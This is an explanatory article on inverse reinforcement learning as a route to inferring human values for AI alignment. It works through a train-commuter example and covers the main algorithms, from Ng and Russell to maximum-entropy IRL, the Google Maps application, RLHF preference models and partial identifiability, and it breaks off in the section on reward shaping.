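# Inferring human values with inverse reinforcement learning: alignment work meant to hold for any AI architecture

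## What it means to infer values from behaviour, and why the work might outlast today's AI

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The name also covers the methods for solving this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step an agent takes, and the agent learns by trial and error to get a high total score. In IRL, an observer starts with the agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function from it.

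The agent under observation may be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot, an animal or another machine. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, care most about the case in which the agent is a human being. Some of them hope that a good account of human values would stay useful whatever architecture advanced AI turns out to have. ("Architecture" means the basic design and training method of a system: a language model that learns from text has one architecture, an agent that learns from rewards has another.)

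### The vocabulary, on the way to work

Take a person who goes to work by train and has two routes. The direct train takes 50 minutes. The other route has a change halfway, and takes 40 minutes if the connection holds and 70 if it fails. (The pair of routes comes from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; the numbers are only illustrative.) Researchers describe a situation like this as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

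- *States* are the situations the person can be in: at home, halfway along the direct line, at the interchange with the connecting train waiting, at the interchange with that train gone, at the office.
- *Actions* are what the person can do in a state. At home there are two, one for each train.
- *Transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Suppose the connection holds on four days out of five.
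- The *reward function*, R, scores each step. If this person cares only about time, the reward for a leg of the journey is minus its length in minutes. The direct line then has two legs of −25. The other route has a leg of −20, followed by −20 with the connection or −50 without it.
- The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step ahead counts γ times its size, and a reward two steps ahead γ² times.

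A *policy*, π, is the rule that gives the person's probability of each action in each state. "Always board the direct train" is a policy, and so is "change trains nine days in ten". The *value function* of a policy is the total future reward to expect from a state s while following that policy:

V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

A γ of 0.9 is unrealistically low for one train ride, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The value of taking the direct train from home is −25 + 0.9 × (−25) = −47.5. The value of taking the route with the change is −20 + 0.9 × (0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−50)) = −43.4. Someone who cares only about travel time should therefore change trains. The *Q-function* gives the expected total for taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards, so −47.5 and −43.4 are the Q-values of the two actions available at home.

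Suppose repairs make the connection fail every other day. The value of the route with a change of trains drops to −51.5, and the direct train becomes the better choice. The value function and the best policy have changed, but the reward function is still minus the number of minutes the trip takes. Much of the case for IRL depends on the reward function staying the same when the other two change.

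### Three things that "values" can mean

People who write about alignment sometimes speak of "the human value function", but they hope to find something closer to a reward function. A value function, in the technical sense, depends on a policy and an environment, and changes when either does. The word "values" is also ambiguous, and covers at least three things that can differ within one person.

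Innate drives are the reward signals that evolution built into the brain. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the alignment of future AI, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a human reward function in which eating when hungry is good, pain is bad, and so on. He places the machinery for it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Our commuter's dislike of standing in the cold would count as an innate drive.

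Most of a person's current wants are learned and more specific than innate drives. Nobody is born wanting to reach the office by nine or to get a seat with enough light to read. Such wants may grow out of innate drives, but a list of those drives would not include them.

What the person would endorse on reflection may differ from both. After adding up the hours, the commuter might conclude that they should have moved closer to work years ago, and still board the same train tomorrow. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student working on alignment at Berkeley, discussed how AI could help people get from what they choose to what they would value with more information. He called the question important but said he had few answers. He added that people who object to factory farming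 may have a different morality from everyone else, or they may have the same morality and have seen more of the facts. If they have the same morality, a system with ordinary human morality and far more information might do better than one would expect.

The interview also touched on coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Hadfield-Menell found the idea interesting but was wary of using it to combine many people's preferences, since whoever chooses how to combine them can use that choice to impose their own morals.

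A person's choices on a station platform tell us most directly about what they want now. The choices reflect innate drives only as shaped by learning, and reflective values only so far as the person already acts on them. Even present wants can change as people act. Hadfield-Menell was considering models in which people discover what they like by trying it. Under such a model, a commuter's journeys in the first month of a new job would reflect trying out options as much as acting on a known preference.

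### The inverse problem and where it came from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies. The repair works on the commuter's line are such a change. A machine that had learned "minutes are bad" could work out the new best route, while one that had copied "change trains" would keep doing that.

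Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the question mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Given a Markov decision process without its reward function, and optimal behaviour in it, the task is to extract the reward function. They suggested using this for apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert, and for finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising. The second use is the one that matters for human values.

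In Skalse and Abate's more general form, the observer sees a policy that someone computed from an unknown reward function R for a particular environment and discount factor. The observer may or may not know the environment's transitions and the discount factor. The task is to recover a reward function as similar as possible to R. In practice, observers rarely see a whole policy; they see trajectories, which are records of states and actions, such as a few months of ticket data.

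The observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the person's reward function produces their actions. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Suppose the commuter takes the direct train every morning under the original timetable. If that choice is optimal, travel times alone cannot explain it, but a dislike of changing trains as strong as five extra minutes of travel could. So could a belief that the connection fails on more than about 35 per cent of days. If the choice need not be optimal, other explanations fit the same ticket data equally well, for instance that the commuter never looked up the other route.

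How much this matters depends on what the result is for. Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who uses IRL to imitate behaviour need not infer the true preferences as long as the imitation works, but someone who wants to know a person's motives must. The best-known successes are engineering ones. Arora and Doshi describe one in which researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report what they believe to be the largest published application so far. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is good evidence that IRL can work at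 scale, but much weaker evidence that the reward function describes what travellers care about, because recommendations can improve even if it doesn't.

Economists asked a similar question long before 1998. Their idea of revealed preference is that choices show what people prefer, and models of dynamic discrete choice extend it to sequences of decisions under uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces one line of descent from Daniel McFadden's choice models of the 1970s to John Rust's dynamic models, then to the maximum-entropy version of IRL in 2008, and then to a method for tuning language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

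*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that dynamic discrete choice, the economists' model, and maximum-entropy IRL are the same statistical model under stated conditions. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option, but each option carries a private bonus or penalty that varies from day to day and that the observer cannot see. In the IRL version, the person instead gets some reward for keeping their choices random. If the private bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with mean zero and unit scale, and the reward for randomness has a weight of one, both versions make the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q). For the commuter who cares only about travel time, both then predict the route with a change of trains on about 98 mornings in 100. In the economists' version, the commuter takes the direct train on the other two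 mornings for a reason the observer cannot see, such as a friend on board, whereas in the IRL version the choice is due to chance. No amount of data on states and actions can show which explanation is right.

Economists also have a practical reason to estimate preferences and not just patterns of behaviour, which is to predict what people would do under policies that haven't been tried. The argument in alignment is similar. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that no one could tell from past data what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under different taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and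 cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results come from a simulation and hold only if buyers' preferences stay the same when the tax changes.

### The argument for architecture independence

In the alignment version of this reasoning, what changes is the machine. Set out as steps, it looks like this:

- P1: Human values are a fact about people and not about machines.
- P2: Observers can learn that fact from what people do, or from their brains.
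- P3: A reward function can express it, and people can write that function down apart from any system that pursues it.
- Conclusion: Knowledge of the reward function is therefore reusable in an AI system of any architecture.

Short statements of the argument tend to omit P2, though in practice the argument depends mostly on it. If P1 and P3 were true but P2 were false, nobody would have the thing that is worth transferring.

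| Step | What would break it | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | There is no stable fact to find, or machines themselves change what people want | "Innate drives as the source of human values" |
| P2 | Different reward functions fit the same behaviour, or observers have the wrong model of human error | "How inverse reinforcement learning turns choices into a reward function"; "Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour"; "Models of people who make mistakes, and the cost of a wrong model"; "Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes"; "Estimating reward functions from animal behaviour and brain recordings" |
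| P3 | What people value has a form that no reward function can take | "Whether a reward function can represent what people value" |
| Conclusion | A machine treats a doubtful estimate as certain, or its design has no place for a reward function | "Acting under uncertainty about what people want"; "Using an inferred reward function in a different kind of AI" |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mainly at DeepMind, had already proposed separating the goal from the system that pursues it. A reward model, trained on the user's feedback, would learn *what* the user wants, and a separate agent would learn *how* to achieve it. Among the advantages listed is that developers could plug a more capable agent into the same setup as agents improved. The paper explicitly assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately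 enough, which is a version of P2. It sets aside the question of whose preferences to use by treating only the case of one agent and one user. P1 also leaves that question unanswered, since it refers to "human values" without saying whose.

Their swap is also a smaller change than the conclusion above requires. The old and new agents both learn from rewards, so the new one can use the reward model. Arora and Doshi also claim only that a learner with the same environment and goals as the expert can use the reward function as it is, and that the function remains "a useful basis" when the specifications differ mildly. Moving a reward function to a new timetable, or to a stronger agent of the same type, is therefore a well-understood idea, but moving it to a different kind of machine is an extrapolation.

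### Whether the architecture will change

This work is pressing because people disagree about what advanced AI will look like. The leading systems of 2026 are language models, but researchers dispute whether language models lead to general AI, which could do the range of things people can do, such as inventing new science or running long projects from start to finish.

Byrnes thinks general AI will use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. He classes it as a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, closer to MuZero (a DeepMind program that learned board games by planning and reward) than to a language model. In his account, a language model gets nearly all its competence from imitating human text, and picks up human-like desires in the same way. A brain-like system would instead get its desires from a reward function that programmers would have to write in code.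 He considers it an unsolved problem to write one that makes kindness matter to the system for its own sake, and this problem is a main interest of his research. If he is right about the architecture, the people building such a system will need to understand human reward functions.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the best forecast comes from extrapolating the progress of language models as developers scale them up. He grants that language models may not lead to general AI, citing Yann LeCun, who thinks the first general AI may use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus, who expects deep learning combined with something else. But he estimates that a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer (the 2017 design behind language models) is about nine years away, with a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three. He bases this on Lindy's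 law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event equals the time since the last one. He also expects laboratories to turn to a new design only once scaling stalls, and then to continue from the same point at the same pace.

The three-year figure is rough, since it rests on a single waiting time. Alexander uses it to answer people who think a new paradigm would put general AI comfortably far off. But if there is a one-in-four chance of a discovery that large within three years, there is also a real chance that alignment work specific to transformers will need redoing soon, though Alexander does not make this point. Someone who rejects Byrnes's forecast could therefore still want some research that does not depend on the current design, as insurance. The value of that research depends partly on how well findings about language models would carry over to a new design, which is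 a separate dispute.

The choice of reward function can also matter without a new architecture. Developers already train language models further by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Byrnes suspects that this makes the models more competent but weakens what they learned from human text. If that training grows, someone will have to decide what to reward.

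## How inverse reinforcement learning turns choices into a reward function

Most IRL algorithms guess a reward function, compute how someone with that reward function would behave, compare the result with the record of what the person did, and improve the guess. This method has three difficulties. Many guesses usually fit the record equally well (see "Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour"). People sometimes act in ways that no sensible guess fits exactly. And working out the behaviour afresh for every guess takes a lot of computing. Each algorithm below was an attempt to fix one or more of these problems in the one before.

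Suppose the commuter's reward depends on only two *features* of a journey, the minutes it takes and the number of changes. With the same discount factor of 0.9 as before, the direct train takes 47.5 discounted minutes and has no changes. The other route takes 43.4 discounted minutes and has 0.9 of a discounted change, because the change comes one step into the journey. The two unknowns are the weights on a minute of travel and on a change of trains.

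### Making the observed behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's basic method takes as input a complete optimal policy and the environment's transitions and discount factor. A policy is optimal if no departure from it pays. When rewards depend only on the state, the reward that the person collects now is the same whatever they do next, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, is a condition on where each action leads:

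Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V^π(s′), for every state s and every action a

The sums run over all possible next states s′. The condition requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after the person's own action as after any other. Since V^π is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, each condition is a linear inequality, and a *linear programme* (a standard routine for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints) can handle many of them at once.

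The inequalities alone don't settle much, because a reward of zero in every state satisfies all of them. So *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* adds a rule for choosing. Among the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities, the programme picks the one that maximises

Σ (value of the person's action − value of the next-best action) − λ · Σ |R(s)|

where both sums run over all states and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The first sum favours reward functions under which a departure would be costly. The second, whose strength λ the observer sets, favours reward functions that are zero in most states. The output is a single reward function.

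For observers who have only trajectories, Ng and Russell replaced the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Suppose the commuter takes the direct train every morning, and let the weight on a minute, a, and the weight on a change, b, lie between −1 and 1. The direct train is then better by 4.1a − 0.9b, and the rule is to choose the weights that make this gap largest. Those are a = 1 and b = −1, which describe a commuter who dislikes changing trains and enjoys every minute on board. If the observer rules out a liking for travel time, the rule gives a = 0, which describes a commuter who doesn't care how long the journey takes. The natural explanation is that minutes and changes are both bad, and that a change is worse than 4.6 minutes of travel. That would also make the direct train better, but the rule never selects it because other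 weights give a larger gap.

Assuming that choices are optimal also makes the inference too sensitive to a single choice. If the commuter takes the other route on even one morning, the two routes must be exactly equal in value, because an optimal commuter would never take the worse one.

### Matching the behaviour, whatever the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng avoided having to choose between reward functions by changing the goal. They wanted a machine that does as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, and showed that this is possible without knowing that function.

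Their method relies on *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies whose feature expectations lie within ε of each other then differ in value by at most ε, for any weights whose absolute values add up to no more than 1. If a machine matches the commuter's average minutes and number of changes, it does equally well under the commuter's reward function.

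The inputs are the expert's trajectories, a list of features, and a program that can solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Average the expert's trajectories to estimate the expert's feature expectations. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
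3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

The output is a collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or mix several by drawing one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average behavior close to the expert's. For a commuter who takes the direct train nine days in ten, the result could be a machine that draws a policy each morning, with a 90% chance of drawing one that takes the direct train.

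Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Their bound is loose. For 15 features, a tolerance of 5 per cent of the highest possible score and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 77,000 trajectories. Yet in their driving simulator, which also had 15 features, one two-minute demonstration was enough for each of five driving styles, including careful driving and hitting as many cars as possible. The researchers judged by eye that the machine had picked up each style, which is a fairly weak test.

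The weights from the driving simulator mostly make sense. The collision weight is −0.077 for the careful driver and +0.234 for the one who aimed at other cars. A third driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other traffic. That driver's collision weight is +0.009, which implies a slight liking for collisions, though the driver was only indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights and that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function.

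### Boltzmann rationality and Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to looking for the reward function, but dropped the idea of returning only one. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every reward function under consideration. To do that, it needs a behavioural model under which mistakes are possible but unlikely, and they chose this one:

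P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s, and Q* is the Q-function of the best policy for the reward function R. This is Boltzmann rationality. (Ramachandran and Amir write α where this text has β.)

The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. For the commuter who cares only about time, the route with a change is better by 4.1 minutes. With β = 0, the commuter picks either route with equal probability. With β = 0.1, they take the better route on 60 mornings in 100, and with β = 1, on 98. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches Ng and Russell's assumption that the person always chooses the best action. For any β above zero, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. At β = 0.1, a commuter will often choose a route four minutes worse, but will choose one an hour worse only about once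 in 400 mornings.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. A commuter with β = 3 who gains 1 by taking the better train behaves exactly like one with β = 1 who gains 3. β also depends on the units of reward, so an observer who measures rewards in seconds instead of minutes has to divide β by 60 to get the same predictions.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula from a weaker assumption. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's choices come, on average, within some distance ε of the best possible reward. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further information to this, and a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This justifies using the formula when the observer knows nothing else about how the person chooses, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. The section "Models of people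 who make mistakes, and the cost of a wrong model" discusses how well the formula describes people.

#### A worked example

An observer considers two hypotheses about what a person values. Under the first, option A is better than option B by 1, and under the second, B is better than A by 1. Before seeing any choices, the observer gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent. The person then chooses A, A and B.

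By the formula, someone picks the option they prefer with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). The rest is multiplication:

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of picking the preferred option | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Probability of A, A, B if A is better | 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144 | 0.953 × 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.043 |
| Probability of A, A, B if B is better | 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053 | 0.047 × 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.002 |
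| Probability that A is better, given the choices | 73% | 95% |

The last row applies Bayes' theorem with even starting odds, dividing the second row by the sum of the second and third. Both columns use the same three choices, so the difference between 73 and 95 per cent comes entirely from the assumed β.

The single choice of B cancels one of the choices of A, so the result is the same as after seeing A once. In general, the odds that A is better are exp(β × (number of As − number of Bs)) to 1. If the person chose A on 51 days and B on 50, an observer who assumes β = 3 would still be 95 per cent sure that A is better. Most people would conclude that the person doesn't much care, but an algorithm can assign probability only to the hypotheses it was given, and neither of these allows for that.

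The choices carry some information about β. If the difference in value is 1, then A, A, B is about four times as probable with β = 1 as with β = 3, because someone with β = 3 would rarely choose B. A longer record would make it clearer which β is right. But usually the observer doesn't know the difference in value either, and can then infer at most the product of β and that difference.

#### From the example to an algorithm

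Ramachandran and Amir's method takes as input a list of states and actions, the environment's transitions, a value for β, and a *prior*, which is the probability assigned to each reward function before the observations. For an adventure game, they suggest a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. For a planning problem, they suggest one under which most states have low rewards and a few, the goals, have high ones. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. If the observer sees the whole of an optimal policy and uses a Laplacian prior, under which most rewards are expected to be close to zero, then the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's method returns, with its penalty λ serving as the prior.

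Bayes' theorem is easy to apply to two possible reward functions. When each of a thousand states has its own reward, there are too many possibilities to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them. Their procedure, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and its best policy. At each step it tries a small change to one of the rewards and checks whether the current policy is still the best. If it isn't, a few rounds of computation are usually enough to find the new best policy, because similar reward functions tend to have similar best policies. The procedure then accepts or rejects the change at random, with the odds set so that it spends most of its time among probable reward functions. It outputs the reward functions it visits, and their average is the best single estimate if large errors count more than small ones. The best policy for that average also minimises the expected loss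 from not knowing the true reward function.

In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The experts were programs that either had learned a nearly optimal policy or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so the test included imperfect behaviour but not human behaviour. The model also assumes that the expert isn't exploring and doesn't change policy over time, so it doesn't apply to the commuter in the first month of a new job.

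Sampling remains slow because each new reward function may require new planning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor, ValueWalk, which samples values instead of rewards. Computing rewards from values is easier than planning, which computes values from rewards, because the reward for an action is just its Q-value minus the discounted value of what comes next.

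### From single choices to whole routes

When behaviour is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies match the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer one of them. Ramachandran and Amir's formula does give definite probabilities, but it assigns them action by action, which can make equally good routes unequally likely. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. The action-by-action formula gives each road out of A half the probability, so the first route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The percentages can be different on the way back from B to A.

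Their solution compares whole trajectories. If f is the list of feature totals along a trajectory ζ, and θ the list of weights, then

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories. Equally good routes now get equal probability. Of all the distributions that match the expert's average features, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference between routes beyond what the match requires. It also settles the choice between mixtures, since there is only one such distribution.

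The algorithm looks for the weights under which the observed trajectories are most probable. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and the slope of log Z(θ) is the average of the features under the model. The direction in which to adjust the weights is therefore

∇L(θ) = (average features in the data) − (average features under the model)

The commuter changes trains on one journey in ten, and the number of changes is the only feature. With a weight of zero, the model predicts a change on half of journeys. The gradient is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the weight must go down. It settles at −2.2, where the model also predicts a change on one journey in ten and the gradient is zero. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds because the features match at that point.

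On a road map there are far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's average in two passes:

1. Start at the destination and work backwards. For every state, add up exp(reward) over all the ways of getting from there to the destination.
2. Divide the sum for each action by the sum for its state, which gives the probability of that action.
3. Start at the origin and work forwards with these probabilities, to get the expected number of visits to each state.
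4. Multiply the visits by the features of each state, subtract the result from the average in the data, adjust the weights, and repeat.

When each action has only one possible outcome, this search can't get stuck at a second-best answer. It produces a set of weights, which determine a probability for every route.

The team tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and each route was described by 22 features. On trips not used for training, the method's most probable route matched 79 per cent of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest route and 77 per cent for the action-by-action formula. The gain over the action-by-action formula is statistically significant but small, so the flaw shown in the three-route example apparently matters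 little when predicting drivers' choices on a real map.

A more serious flaw appears when outcomes are uncertain. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. In step 1, this means averaging exp(reward) over the possible outcomes, and that average depends almost entirely on the best ones. Suppose the commuter's connection fails every other day, and count each minute as −1 without discounting. The route with a change then takes 55 minutes on average, and the direct train takes 50. But the approximation scores the route with a change as if it took 40.7 minutes, barely more than when everything goes well. If a commuter sensibly takes the direct train, the method therefore wrongly attributes to them a strong dislike of changing. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this flaw by basing each choice only on what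 the person can know when they make it.

### Training the policy and the reward function together

All of these algorithms must solve a planning problem each time the weights change, to work out how a person with those weights would behave. This is feasible on a road map, but for a robot with a dozen joints it may take hours per round, and it often requires transition probabilities that nobody knows.

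In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon replaced the inner loop by training two neural networks against each other. The method needs the expert's trajectories and an environment or simulator in which the machine can act. One network is the policy, and the other is a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's. In each round, the policy acts for a while, the classifier trains on the new examples, and the policy takes a step of ordinary reinforcement learning. The classifier serves as the reward function, rewarding the policy for actions it mistakes for the expert's. The policy only has to improve a little each round, rather than become optimal for each intermediate version of the classifier.

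As with Abbeel and Ng's method, the output is a policy. If the training works perfectly, the classifier can no longer tell the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's and gives the same answer for everything, leaving no reward function to transfer to another machine. Later adversarial methods give the classifier a special form from which researchers can extract a reward function. Adversarial training can also be unstable. Partly for this reason, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, kept the planning step and looked for ways to reduce the computation it needs.

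### Comparisons, corrections and instructions

People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrating a task. Jeon and colleagues noticed that one formula covers most of them. The observer has to specify two things: the set of options from which the person was choosing, and what each option would mean for the machine's behaviour. If ψ(c) is the behaviour that corresponds to option c, then

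P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

with the sum over all the options c′. In this formula r scores a whole trajectory, so it plays the part of the total reward.

| What the person does | The options | What an option means for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Says which of two trajectories is better | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
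| Pushes a robot's arm aside | Every push the person could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly so that it follows the push |
| Gives an instruction such as "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction under consideration | An average over the trajectories that comply with it |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on as planned |

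The inferred reward function depends heavily on which options the observer thinks the person had. Jeon and colleagues show this with the instruction not to go into the water. A robot that never moves would comply, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still could have said so. Once "stand still" is an option, choosing the other instruction is evidence that the person wants something else. Similarly, pressing the off switch is informative only because the person could have left it alone. In these cases the options exist only in the observer's model, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who gets them wrong may infer a worse reward function.

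Since all the evidence has the same form, an observer can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind has its own β, which determines how much it counts. If a person's corrections have β = 3 and their comparisons have β = 1, one correction counts as much as three comparisons between options that are equally far apart. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, when the machine had little information about the reward function, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

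The first row of the table is also the model behind *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the method for tuning language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. With two options, the formula becomes

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂)))

Statisticians have known this formula since 1952 as the Bradley–Terry model. Developers collect many choices between two answers and train a neural network, the reward model, to give the answers scores r₁ and r₂ that make these choices as probable as possible. They usually set β to 1 and let the scores take on whatever scale fits. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. So the example with A, A and B could also describe three people rating two answers from a chatbot, where two prefer A and one prefers B. Under the formula, their disagreement counts as an error by somebody, even if the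 three want different things.

Comparisons have a practical advantage over demonstrations. Leike and colleagues point out that someone who demonstrates a task must know how to do it nearly optimally, so a machine that learns from demonstrations seldom gets far beyond human level. Someone who compares two results only has to recognise the better one. Leike and colleagues state as an assumption that this is easier for many of the tasks that matter. The section "Using an inferred reward function in a different kind of AI" covers what else changes when the machine is a language model.

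### IRL in use

Developers use the formula in training language models that have a very large number of users, which is probably its widest use in 2025 and 2026. Google Maps is still the best-documented large application of IRL in the original sense, which starts from what people do rather than what they say they prefer. The figures for that application date from 2023.

Barnes and colleagues worked with a road network of 200 million states and two weeks of trips. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. Their baseline took the fastest route, after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, the recommended route matched the driver's own route exactly on 50 per cent of trips, up from 43 per cent with the baseline. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in a set of test cities, the share rose from 45 to 56 per cent.

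To reduce computation, Barnes and colleagues combined several of the algorithms above. Their model assumes that a driver weighs all the options for the next H steps, with some randomness, and follows the best route after that. With H = 1 the method is the same as Ramachandran and Amir's, and with no limit on H it is the same as Ziebart's. The best setting was H = 10, which also trained 70 per cent faster than Ziebart's method. They suggest that people may plan like this, carefully for the near part of a journey and roughly for the rest. The evidence for that is thin, because in the test cities each of the three behavioural models exactly matched between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of car trips.

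The size of the reward function did make a difference. A simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.5 per cent of car trips in the test cities. Adding a neural network and a separate reward for every stretch of road raised this to 50.3 per cent.

The system's reward function could be reused with a planning method other than the one that helped produce it. The team computed the reward of every stretch of road once, stored the results, and used a fast route-finding program of a different kind to answer users' requests. But both methods used the same map, and reuse was limited even between regions. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward function for each region, and accuracy dropped when they tried one outside its own region.

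Part of the reason may be that many of the 360 million numbers in the reward function have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so training gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled the error and improved the recommendations. Barnes and colleagues present this as a useful way to find mistakes in the map. They also warn that some learned rewards will not reflect what users prefer, even after considerable effort to remove bad routes from the data.

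## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because all policies get the same reward. It therefore fits the commuter's ticket data, and anyone else's. Ng and Russell excluded it with an extra rule for choosing between reward functions, but it is only the simplest of many that fit. Researchers use the term *partial identifiability* when several reward functions fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is.

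The zero reward is fairly easy to exclude. Someone with no preference between two routes would presumably switch between them now and then. If the observer assumes that people take each of their optimal actions at least some of the time, a commuter who always changes trains can't be indifferent. Skalse and Abate prove that without such an assumption, even a complete record of optimal behaviour doesn't show which policies are optimal for the person. The reward functions in the rest of this section are harder to exclude.

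### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the ambiguity using *transformations*, changes to a reward function that leave the behaviour unchanged.

The simplest way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If a commuter cares only about travel time and starts to mind every minute twice as much, the best route stays the same.

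*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent follows a two-step path from a start state through a middle state to an end state, with γ = 0.9. The first step's reward is 0 and the second's is 10, so the discounted return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 in the middle state and 0 at the start and end, the first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the second becomes 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. The discounted return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

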